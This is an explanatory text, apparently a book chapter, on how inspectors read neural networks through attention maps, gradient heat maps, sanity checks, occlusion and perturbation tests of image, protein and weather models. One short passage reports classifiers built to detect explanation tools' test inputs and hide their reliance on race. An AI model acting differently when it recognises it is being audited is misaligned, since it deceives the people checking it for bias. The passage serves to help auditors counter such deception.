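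In models of single cells, the biological labels can also be ambiguous. Posner and colleagues describe a study of Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from measurements of gene activity. The study found that their attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Two genes can be active together because a third one controls both. A probe trained to recognise regulation could therefore score well by reading joint activity alone. An inspector can check for this by grouping gene pairs with similar joint activity and shuffling the labels within each group.

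## Attention highlighting: heat maps of where the model looked

To see which part of a particular photograph or protein led to the output, inspectors usually use a heat map, which colours each part of the input by its supposed importance. A probe doesn't show this, because it tests only whether a layer contains some property. Many papers call heat maps "attention maps", but the term covers two different calculations. A transformer computes attention weights whenever it runs, and an inspector can save and display them. A gradient heat map requires an extra backward pass and works for any network with gradients, even one without attention. The two go wrong in different ways, so readers need to know which kind a published heat map is before they can judge it.

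### How a transformer computes attention weights

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and gives each patch an embedding, known as a token. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches. Many networks add a class token, which gathers information from the patches and passes it to the classifier. Each attention head then updates every token in four steps:

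1. Multiply the token's embedding by three learned tables of weights. This gives three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. Compare the token's query with the key of every token, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Divide each total by √d, where d is the length of the lists.
3. Convert these scores with a softmax into attention weights, which add up to 1.
4. Multiply every token's value by its attention weight and add up the results. The network uses this sum to update the token.

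The queries and keys therefore determine how heavily one token draws on another, and the values determine what it receives. With 196 patches and a class token, each head produces a 197 by 197 table of weights. Hegazy, in *Deep Learning Interpretability*, explains that inspectors read the class token's row because it shows how heavily that token draws on each patch. They arrange the row's 196 patch weights in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge it to cover the photograph.

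### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose the class token's scores for two patches are 2.2 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the first patch is bright on the map and the second is nearly dark. But if the first patch's value is 0.01 and the second's is 5, the first contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the sum and the second contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, about 56 times as much. The map shows only the weights, so the first patch looks more important even though it contributes less.

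Real values are lists of numbers, and researchers measure the size of a list by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) plots cases in which tokens with little attention have values with very large norms, so the mismatch occurs in practice. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes displaying the norm of each value after multiplying it by its weight. This correction takes little computation and removes the error in the example. It still describes only one step in one head, and a large contribution may have no effect on the output if another contribution cancels it or later layers do not use it.

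### Combining heads and layers

A transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer produces 144 tables for every photograph, so an inspector has to select or combine them. The simplest method is to average the heads in the last layer, but this can hide a specialised head, such as the one Cruz found mattered most in certain chess puzzles. The last layer is also a poor guide to the original patches, because by then each token contains information from many others.

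Attention rollout tries to account for this mixing. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each layer, the inspector averages the heads to get a table Ā and computes

Â = 0.5·Ā + 0.5·I

where I is the table in which every token draws only on itself. It represents the residual connection, which carries each token's old embedding past the attention step. She then multiplies the tables of all the layers together and reads the class token's row.

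Take a two-layer network with a class token and two patches, A and B. In the first layer, B draws entirely on A, while A and the class token draw only on themselves. In the second layer, the class token draws entirely on B. A map of the last layer shows only B. Rollout gives half the weight to the class token itself and half to B, then divides B's half equally between B and A. The final weights are 0.5 for the class token, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for A, so the map now includes A, which supplied some of B's information.

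*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) compared rollout with raw attention in language models. Rollout agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with scores from blanking out parts of the input. The paper also tested attention flow. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes this method as treating attention weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computing the maximum flow back to each input token. Rollout gives more focused maps than attention flow, which tends to spread its weight over the most attended tokens.

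Rollout still uses attention weights instead of contributions, and it assumes that attention and the residual connection always matter equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a summary of how attention spreads information, rather than an exact account of how the activations develop. Rollout also does not account for which class the inspector is asking about, so for a photograph of a dog beside a cat, it gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat".

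Gradient-weighted versions address the last problem by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight. Suppose the weighted sum in the two-value example is the logit. The gradient for each weight is then the corresponding value, so the products, 0.009 and 0.5, exactly equal the true contributions. In a deep network the match is only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes.

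### Bright spots on empty backgrounds

In many large vision transformers, the brightest parts of the attention map lie on plain background such as a wall or an empty sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) linked these spots in DINOv2, an image network from Meta, to a few tokens with very large norms. Most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. The high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

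Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what each contained. The probes located an ordinary token's patch in the photograph 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's patch only 22.8% of the time. They identified the type of aircraft correctly 17.1% of the time from ordinary tokens and 79.1% of the time from high-norm ones. The network seems to discard the details of an uninformative patch and use its token to store information about the whole image.

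A bright spot on the sky may therefore represent information about the aircraft. The map shows where the token started, but not where the information it now holds came from. An inspector who took the map literally might wrongly report that the network relies on the background.

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding *registers*, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The network learns during training to use them as storage, and it discards them from its output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though the main experiments used four. Registers also helped LOST, a program that finds objects from a network's features without labels, when those features came from DINOv2. Its score on one standard collection rose from 35.3 to 55.4. With OpenCLIP, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

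Developers have since made registers part of new designs. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four in every model. *AGNFormer I* (2026), which reconstructs the spectra of active galactic nuclei, worked best with one register. Inspectors normally leave registers out of the map, which can mislead in a new way. If 70% of the class token's attention goes to registers, the map shows only how the other 30% is distributed, usually rescaled to the full range of colours. The registers' share should appear beside the map.

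#### What later studies changed

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2, but found exceptions in other networks. In the next smaller DINOv2, a patch could be very bright on the attention map without having a high norm. Some small networks had high-norm tokens too, and a small OpenCLIP had larger norms than a bigger version. In Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, high-norm tokens kept more pixel detail than ordinary ones, the reverse of DINOv2. An inspector therefore needs to plot norms and attention separately for her own network.

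In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found the neurons that create the spots. In one OpenCLIP network, fewer than ten neurons consistently had high activations on the affected patches. The researchers could move the spots anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying these activations to other positions and setting them to zero elsewhere. They could also move the spots into an extra token added to the finished network. This cleaned DINOv2's attention maps, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on its output stayed at 86.3%.

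This is the best evidence that a spot's location on the image means little. The stored information does matter, because OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere.

That result complicates a claim in *DEX-AR* (2026), which makes heat maps for models that describe images. Its gradient-weighted maps leave the high-norm patches dark, and *DEX-AR* concludes that these patches do not drive the choice of words such as "cat". But a small gradient shows only that small changes to a patch have little effect. The models also differ, so both findings may be correct. Still, a cleaner map alone is not evidence that the network can work without those patches.

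Removing high norms does not necessarily make the map highlight the object, either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how closely its final embedding resembled the class token's. People often display this score as a similar map, although it is not an attention weight. The highest-scoring patch lay inside a box around the labelled object 42.7% of the time for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers and 68.4% for a convolutional network.

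Shi and colleagues also found that removing the highest-scoring half of the patches from the photographs did not reduce accuracy, but removing the lowest-scoring 70% reduced it sharply. The map was therefore brightest where the pixels mattered least to the network's accuracy. Shi and colleagues suggest that training with one label per image encourages the network to spread information about the object into the background tokens, which are more numerous.

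It is less clear what registers store. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of token. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the network's original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for features from high-norm patches. However, they used the smallest DINOv2, in which Darcet's and Baxevanakis's groups found no true high-norm patches. They took the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms, so the small effect may not hold for the spots in larger networks. Removing the five least active register features reduced similarity by almost as much (47.05%) as removing the most active ones, so the damage hardly depended on which features they removed.

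Maps of the registers' own attention need similar caution. *Acting Through Registers* (2026) examines models that control robots and shows attention maps for four selected combinations of register and head. Two emphasise the robot's gripper, and someone who saw only those might easily conclude that one of the registers is dedicated to it. Another map spreads across several objects, and the paper explicitly does not infer that each register has a fixed role.

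### Protein contacts as a favourable case

Attention is easier to check when independent measurements show which connections are real. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. Structures measured in the laboratory show these contacts. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues found attention heads in protein models that place a much larger share of their attention on contacts than expected by chance.

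Rao, Meier and colleagues went further in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (2020). They fitted a simple linear classifier to the attention weights of all heads and used it to predict contacts. Twenty proteins with known structures were enough to train it, so most of the work must already have been present in the weights. An inspector can follow the same procedure:

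1. Take the attention weights between every pair of residues. Add the two directions together, because contact is mutual but attention need not be.
2. Correct for residues that receive attention from everywhere, which can obscure the pairs much as high-norm patches obscure a photograph.
3. Leave out pairs that are close together in the chain, since neighbours touch in any protein.
4. Train the classifier on a few proteins and test it on proteins from other families.

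The comparison uses a physical fact, so it does not depend on whether a picture looks sensible. Like a probe, though, it shows what the weights contain, not whether the model uses them to predict hidden amino acids. The choice of facts also matters, as shown by the confusion between joint activity and regulation in single-cell models.

### Heat maps from gradients

Convolutional networks have no attention weights to display, and even for transformers an inspector may want a map for one particular class. Gradients provide one. (She can also make a heat map by covering parts of the input in turn, and either kind can form a row of the echo matrix in the next section.)

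The plain gradient map is the simplest kind of heat map. The inspector runs the network forwards on an image, chooses a class logit and runs backwards to get the logit's gradient with respect to every pixel. She takes absolute values and, for a colour image, keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The method needs only one backward run and few choices. The map shows how sensitive the logit is to small changes in each pixel, which may differ greatly from how much the pixel contributes to the logit.

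The two-input detector shows this difference. At (1, 1), h1 is well below its threshold, so the gradient is zero for both inputs, but removing both signs would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

*Integrated Gradients* avoids this failure by collecting gradients along a path. The inspector chooses a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. She then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, computes the gradient at many points and averages them. The credit for input i is

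(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

For the detector, let the baseline be (0, 0). Along the line from there to (1, 1), both gradients are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The table compares the two methods on all four natural inputs.

| Input | Output | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
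| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The plain gradient is zero whenever a sign is present and large only when both are absent. (At (1, 0) and (0, 1), its value depends on how the software defines the gradient at the corner of a ReLU.) The main argument for Integrated Gradients is that its credits always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

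The baseline is also the method's weak point. The output is already 1 at (0.5, 0.5), so with that baseline neither input would receive credit at (1, 1). With a black baseline for photographs, black pixels never receive credit, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. The line also passes through inputs that never occur in practice.

*Grad-CAM* works on a convolutional layer, usually the last, and takes five steps:

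1. Save the layer's activations, which form one small grid for each channel.
2. Compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to every activation in the layer.
3. Average the gradients over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each grid by its channel's weight and add the grids together.
5. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

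Suppose one channel has an activation of 2 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 in the bottom right and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 1 in the top left and −0.6 in the bottom right. Step 5 sets the second number to zero, so the map doesn't show evidence against the class. Grad-CAM is quick, gives different maps for different classes and usually produces compact regions that people can read. Its grid is often only 7 by 7, so enlarging it can put the evidence in the wrong place, as happens with ProtoPNet's patches.

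#### Reducing the noise

Plain gradient maps of photographs are full of scattered dots. Hegazy attributes the dots to abrupt changes in a ReLU network's gradients as units cross their thresholds. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of the photograph, 25 in Hegazy's example, each with different random noise added. The dots mostly cancel out, but the result describes the network's average behaviour near the photograph rather than on the photograph alone.

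Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, change the backward run itself and leave the network's output unchanged. Their method lets part of the signal through a ReLU even when its input is negative, and more when the unit is close to its threshold. At (1, 1), where the input to h1 is −1, one natural setting of the method lets 16% of the signal through, so both of the detector's inputs receive 0.16 instead of zero.

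Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with this softened signal in four kinds of map, for three networks, and scored the results on five measures of faithfulness, stability and location. The scores improved in 46 of 60 comparisons. The signal is promising as a general improvement, but it is no longer the exact gradient.

Most programs rescale each heat map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A map with almost no gradient anywhere can then look as convincing as one with a strong gradient in a single place. Inspectors should use one colour scale for all the maps they compare and print the values beside it.

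### Scrambling the network

An inspector can test a heat map by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers. The network no longer recognises anything, so a map of how it recognises dogs should change completely. If the map still outlines the dog, it probably reflects the photograph or the network's general design more than anything learned in training.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, turned this idea into a standard test. It gives the example f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights must give a different map. For real networks, the test randomises the layers either cumulatively, from the output back towards the input, or one at a time while keeping the rest. After each change, the inspector compares the new map with the original, for example by rank correlation.

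The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, while those from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation lets only positive signals pass backward through each ReLU, which produces sharp, almost photographic pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, so the two methods with the sharpest pictures were the least informative about what the network had learned.

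*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a similar division among eight methods. Those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. But the paper reports that results can depend on how the weights are randomised.

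*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the test more directly by showing that its outcome depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both follow its edges. The study therefore used images containing two objects and networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed. Its earlier failure may reflect the test images as well as the method.

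The dispute weakens the case for rejecting a method after one failed test, but if an inspector's map hardly changes when she scrambles her own network's weights, that map gives her no evidence about the network's training. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since a program that used the weights as a seed for random dots would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly under randomisation and takes this as evidence that they show what the model sees, but the test only rules out maps that ignore the weights.

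### Chest X-rays and the experts' markings

Hospitals need to know whether a diagnostic network has examined the right part of a scan, so researchers have compared heat maps with areas marked by radiologists. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven kinds of map on ten findings. Grad-CAM generally matched the markings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

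Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). For collapsed lungs, the best map scored 0.224 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the markings. A network trained specifically to outline the collapse scored 0.404. Five of the eight methods failed the randomisation test on the collapsed-lung network, and two failed it on a pneumonia network. Every method failed at least one of the study's criteria, which also included whether repeated training gave similar maps.

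These studies are good evidence that a doctor should not use such heat maps to find the edges of a lesion. They are weaker evidence about whether the maps correctly show what the network used, because radiologists mark the disease and the network may use something else. Hegazy describes a skin cancer classifier that had learned to recognise the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious lesions. An accurate map of that classifier would highlight the ruler, and so would match a dermatologist's marking less well than a map that wrongly highlighted the lesion.

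A heat map's agreement with an expert therefore measures its plausibility. A poor match has at least two possible causes, a misleading map or a network that relies on the wrong thing, and the score doesn't show which is responsible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) advises using attention maps as qualitative pictures, not as faithful measurements.

### Training a network to produce the desired map

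If a heat map shows a network relying on the wrong area of an image, a developer can train it with a penalty for placing importance outside the right area. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this changes the network's behaviour or only its map. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually predicted the right class. Because they built the images themselves, they could test each network on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone.

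They compared training on the gradient maps with changing the training images. The first approach penalised maps that highlighted anything outside the clothing, or trained the maps to match its outline. The second included adding copies of the images with the background removed. Training on the maps increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less.

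Removing the background worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing. It helped much less when the shortcut was a colour tint over the whole image, because the tint remained on the clothing.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness by altering the features that each map ranked as important. In one case with a strong corner shortcut, combining both approaches made the network more accurate, increased its reliance on the clothing and moved the maps in the same direction. But the maps became less faithful, apparently because the training had moved them further than it had changed the network's behaviour, and the network still relied partly on the square. The original maps were more faithful because they highlighted the square that the original network used.

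The experiment used artificial images, and natural shortcuts may behave differently. It is still a good reason to ask a developer whether the heat map was part of the training objective. If it was, a sensible-looking map is no longer independent evidence, and the inspector should instead test the network on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### What about the highlighted area?

Even a faithful map identifies the inputs that matter without showing the rule that combines them. The detector's credits at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0.5. A different detector with the formula y = (x1 + x2)/2 would have the same credits and output for that input. But if one sign disappeared, the original detector would still output 1, while the other would output 0.5.

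The same ambiguity can affect a diagnosis. Doctors treat some collapsed lungs by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube may lie in the same area as the collapse. A heat map that correctly highlights this area cannot show whether the network detected the collapsed lung or the tube. A network that relies on the tube would be useless for patients who have not yet been treated. To find out which one the network detects, the inspector needs scans that show one without the other, or a way to remove the tube from a scan and measure how the output changes.

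## Sonar-style probing: disturbing the input and reading what comes back

An inspector can test whether a network detected the collapsed lung or the tube beside it by erasing the tube from the scan, running the network again and measuring how far the score falls. This is sonar-style probing, and the resulting change in the model's output or activations is the *echo*. The name describes the method by analogy with a ship's sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up what returns. Researchers often call these perturbation or sensitivity tests.

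SONAR, in capitals, is an unrelated model from Meta that turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, and back into text in the same language or another. Participants in a research training programme studied it in two projects of a few days each and described them on a forum. One project found that adding a suitable vector to a sentence's embedding could change "dog" to "cat" in the decoded text, even at one chosen position, but this failed when the new word would have made the sentence ungrammatical. Across about 300 pairs of sentences, the English and Spanish versions differed by almost the same vector every time, yet adding that vector left the decoded text unchanged, so this may be another case of readable but unused information. The other project fitted linear probes, which recognised valid computer code with 96% accuracy, grammatical sentences with 93% and correct additions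 with 76%, but could not read the state of a chessboard from a list of moves.

### From disturbance to echo

The same procedure works for photographs, proteins and weather:

1. Choose what to change, by how much and where.
2. Run the model on the undisturbed input x and save the output f(x). If the model uses random numbers, fix them or average many runs.
3. Apply the disturbance δ and run the model again.
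4. Subtract to get the echo, E = f(x + δ) − f(x).
5. Repeat with other places, other sizes and other inputs.
6. Repeat with a matched control, which is the same operation with random content of equal size.

Suppose covering a dog's ear with a grey square lowers the "dog" logit by 1.5. If grey squares of the same size placed at random lower it by 0.2 on average, the ear probably matters. If they lower it by 1.4, most of the drop comes from adding a grey square anywhere in the image.

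Varying the size of the disturbance shows the range over which a result holds. If doubling the disturbance doubles the change in the output, the model behaves linearly over that range, and a gradient would have given the same answer. In the two-input detector, raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 while x2 is 0 raises the output by 0.5, and raising it to 1 raises the output by 1. Raising it to 2 still raises the output by only 1, because h1 has already reached zero.

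### Covering parts of an image

In *occlusion*, the inspector slides a patch across a photograph and records how much the class logit falls at each position. Zeiler and Fergus made the method well known for image classifiers in 2014. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide moved in steps of 8 pixels has 25 positions in each direction, which means 625 runs. Colouring each position by the drop in the logit produces a heat map.

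The patch size affects the result. A small patch can separate an eye from a nose, but the network may still recognise the dog from what remains visible. A large patch hides more of this evidence, but it also blurs the map and may cover two objects at once. Running several sizes shows whether the bright area depends on the patch size.

Occlusion fails on the detector at (1, 1), where both signs are present and either one is enough. Covering the first sign gives (0, 1), covering the second gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 1 in both cases. The occlusion map is therefore blank, even though the output depends on the signs.

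*RISE*, short for randomised input sampling for explanation, hides many parts of a photograph at once. It makes a small grid of random on and off cells, enlarges it to the size of the photograph and uses it as a mask. It repeats this several thousand times and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that left that pixel visible.

With two inputs there are only four masks, so the calculation for (1, 1) fits in a table.

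| Signs left visible | Input to the detector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

The average output is 1 when the first sign is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The same is true of the second sign. RISE finds what occlusion missed because one of its masks hides both signs.

The usual RISE map can mislead because it shows only the average output over masks that leave a pixel visible. At (1, 0), the absent second sign scores 0.5 on that map, although its visibility makes no difference. Subtracting the average for masks that hide it gives the correct score of zero. The map also can't show effects much smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.01 for a difference calculated from 4,000 masks if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3.

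### What to put in the gap

A digital image cannot represent a missing region, so the region has to be filled with something. Common *fill-in values* are black, grey, blur, noise and generated content. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) say a fill-in should remove information while keeping the image natural for the network, but no existing fill-in they tried did both. Fill-ins that removed information more effectively produced images that were less like the training images in the network's embeddings. With most fill-ins, the network confidently named a class even when the fill-in covered the whole image.

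The choice of disturbance can reverse a result, even in a model with no hidden layers. In the model y = 3·x1 + x2 with the input (1, 5), replacing one value at a time with zero changes the output by 3 for x1 and 5 for x2, so x2 looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so x1 looks more important. For linear models, Picard and colleagues prove that zero fill-in favours occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients in deletion tests, while added noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

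Deletion tests, a common check on heat maps, replace the highest-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the class score falls. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 kinds of heat map on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking of the heat maps changed substantially with the fill-in, the content that replaces the deleted pixels. Insertion tests, which start from a completely filled image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, gave steadier rankings. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the steadiness may mainly reflect how the network handles such images. A published claim that one heat map is more faithful than another therefore means little unless the paper reports which fill-in it used.

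Filling a removed area with generated content can put back the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues describe a photograph of a husky that a classifier recognises by the snow behind it. A generator that fills the background will paint more snow, so the score hardly changes and the inspector may wrongly conclude that the background doesn't matter. If it fills the area of the dog instead, it may add even more of the evidence the classifier uses.

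They propose an image built with MACO to bring the activations just before the classifier's last layer as close to zero as possible. The image differs greatly between networks, which supports their argument that no fixed colour means "nothing" to every network. It also gave a better compromise than the other fill-ins, but part of that success follows from the design, because activations near zero almost guarantee low logits. Building the image requires gradients, so an auditor with black-box access can't use it.

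The detector shows how an unnatural fill-in can hide a real dependence. Each sign is present in half of the four natural inputs, so its average is 0.5. Replacing both signs at (1, 1) with that average gives (0.5, 0.5), where the output is still 1. Replacing them with 0 gives a natural input and an output of 0. An inspector should try several fill-ins, show the filled images beside the map and rely mainly on effects that persist across fill-ins.

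#### When the model recognises the test

Unnatural inputs also make deliberate deception possible. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that explain a decision by changing parts of an input and measuring how the output changes. They built classifiers that used a sensitive attribute such as race to decide real cases, but switched to a harmless attribute when an added component detected the tools' artificial cases. The tools then tended to report the harmless attribute as the reason for the decisions.

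Geirhos and colleagues' fooling circuit works the same way, but Slack's version defeats tests that need only outputs. An auditor can make this deception harder by testing with pairs of real cases that differ mainly in one property, such as scans of similar patients with and without a chest tube. To treat these scans differently from everyday cases, a classifier would have to recognise them without a grey square marking them as tests.

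### Changing one letter of a sequence

In DNA and proteins, an inspector can replace one letter with another, so she doesn't need to invent a blank. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of 1,000 has 3,000 possible single-letter changes. She can try them all and arrange the resulting changes in the model's output in a grid, with a column for each position and a row for each new letter. If almost every change in a run of ten positions lowers the predicted activity of a gene, the model probably relies on something there, such as a site where a regulatory protein attaches.

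For a model such as ESM-2, which predicts hidden amino acids, the usual score compares two probabilities at the hidden position. If the model gives the original leucine a probability of 0.40 and proline 0.01, the score for that substitution is ln(0.01/0.40), or about −3.7. The model predicts that proline is unlikely there, based on the proteins in its training data. The score can help predict whether the altered protein would work, but only a laboratory measurement can confirm it.

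Single changes miss redundant sites, as occlusion does. A stretch of DNA may contain two similar attachment sites, either of which is enough for a high prediction, so damaging one has no effect. Testing pairs of changes would reveal this, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and a protein of 100 amino acids has 1,786,950 double substitutions. Shuffling the letters within a whole suspected site requires far fewer tests. Shuffling equally long stretches elsewhere provides a matched control, and repeating the test in other sequences shows whether the site matters only in one context.

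### A push on the atmosphere

Weather is a better case for probing than image classification, because physics limits how fast a local disturbance can spread and predicts many of the patterns it should produce, whereas nobody knows in advance how a classifier's score should respond to a grey patch on a dog. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) used this physics to examine Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations.

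They started from the average atmosphere for a season, x̄. This state is smoother than any real day, and Pangu would normally change it at the next step. Hakim and Masanam therefore measured that change once and subtracted it at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is one step of Pangu and f is an optional steady push. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at x̄, so any departure from x̄ is the echo. In all four experiments, a local disturbance spread outwards from its source. The researchers had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents that.

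One experiment lowered the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface by 100 metres in one region without adding any wind. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it was moving at about 10 metres per second and had turned clockwise, and after six it was moving nearly along the height contours. The Earth's rotation should produce this turn in about that time. At the equator, where the rotation has little effect on the wind's direction, the turn was slower.

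The other experiments also gave sensible results. Steady heating of 0.1 degrees a day near the equator produced waves that reached both hemispheres and were stronger in the winter hemisphere. A disturbance over the western North Pacific grew into storms, which were much weaker when Hakim and Masanam used the summer average. Low-pressure systems in the Atlantic became hurricanes only if they started at least about 5 hectopascals deep, and a strong one decayed when the air contained no water vapour.

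This is good evidence that Pangu learned more than a sequence of familiar weather maps, since the average atmosphere and the windless low are both unlike its training data. But Hakim and Masanam judged the results against theory and earlier studies, without running the same experiments in a physics-based model. The agreement is therefore mostly in the pattern, and these tests don't show how accurate the numbers are. Pangu also consists of four separate networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The response jumps where a forecast switches between networks, and an inspector could easily mistake the jump for weather.

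#### Much smaller disturbances

The model's response becomes less physically realistic when the disturbance is tiny. In the real atmosphere, very small errors are thought to grow extremely fast around thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales, a "butterfly effect" that limits forecasts to about two weeks even with almost perfect measurements.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran five forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured the spread as the sum of the variances of the east-west and north-south winds. When the starting differences were as large as the uncertainty in current measurements, the models largely agreed. Pangu's spread after three days was about half of ICON's.

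They then made the starting differences 1,000 times smaller. ICON's spread grew rapidly in the first few hours, but Pangu's grew only by a factor of 3.1 in three days and ended up about 100,000 times too small. Pangu's maps of the spread looked much the same, apart from their magnitude, for large and tiny disturbances, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.21 for ICON at a similar resolution. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

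Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models in a larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small disturbances did not grow quickly at first. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on whether the calculation ran on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip. Anyone who probes a network with very small disturbances should therefore repeat the test on different hardware or with more decimal places, because rounding errors can also produce a response.

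In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design on Lorenz 96, a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. In networks trained on complete data, tiny errors grew rapidly, as they should, but forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

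Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu by running each of its four networks alone. In the 24-hour network, errors of any size grew slowly, and forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour network, tiny errors grew almost as they do in ICON, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers don't claim that this growth is the real butterfly effect, because the fastest growth did not always occur near rain and the one-hour network produced more small-scale variation than its training data contain. The Lorenz experiment is better evidence for their explanation, because its networks differed only in their data.

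Newer models add random numbers themselves to produce a range of forecasts. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models with a physics-based system and found that errors moved to larger scales over time, as expected. They report that the models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. But at scales of about 400 kilometres, three of the four started with roughly as much spread as the physics-based system, whose spread had no room left to grow. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, started with little enough spread to test the claim at that scale, and its spread did not catch up. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021, the date that Selz and Craig used.

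#### Searching for the most influential disturbance

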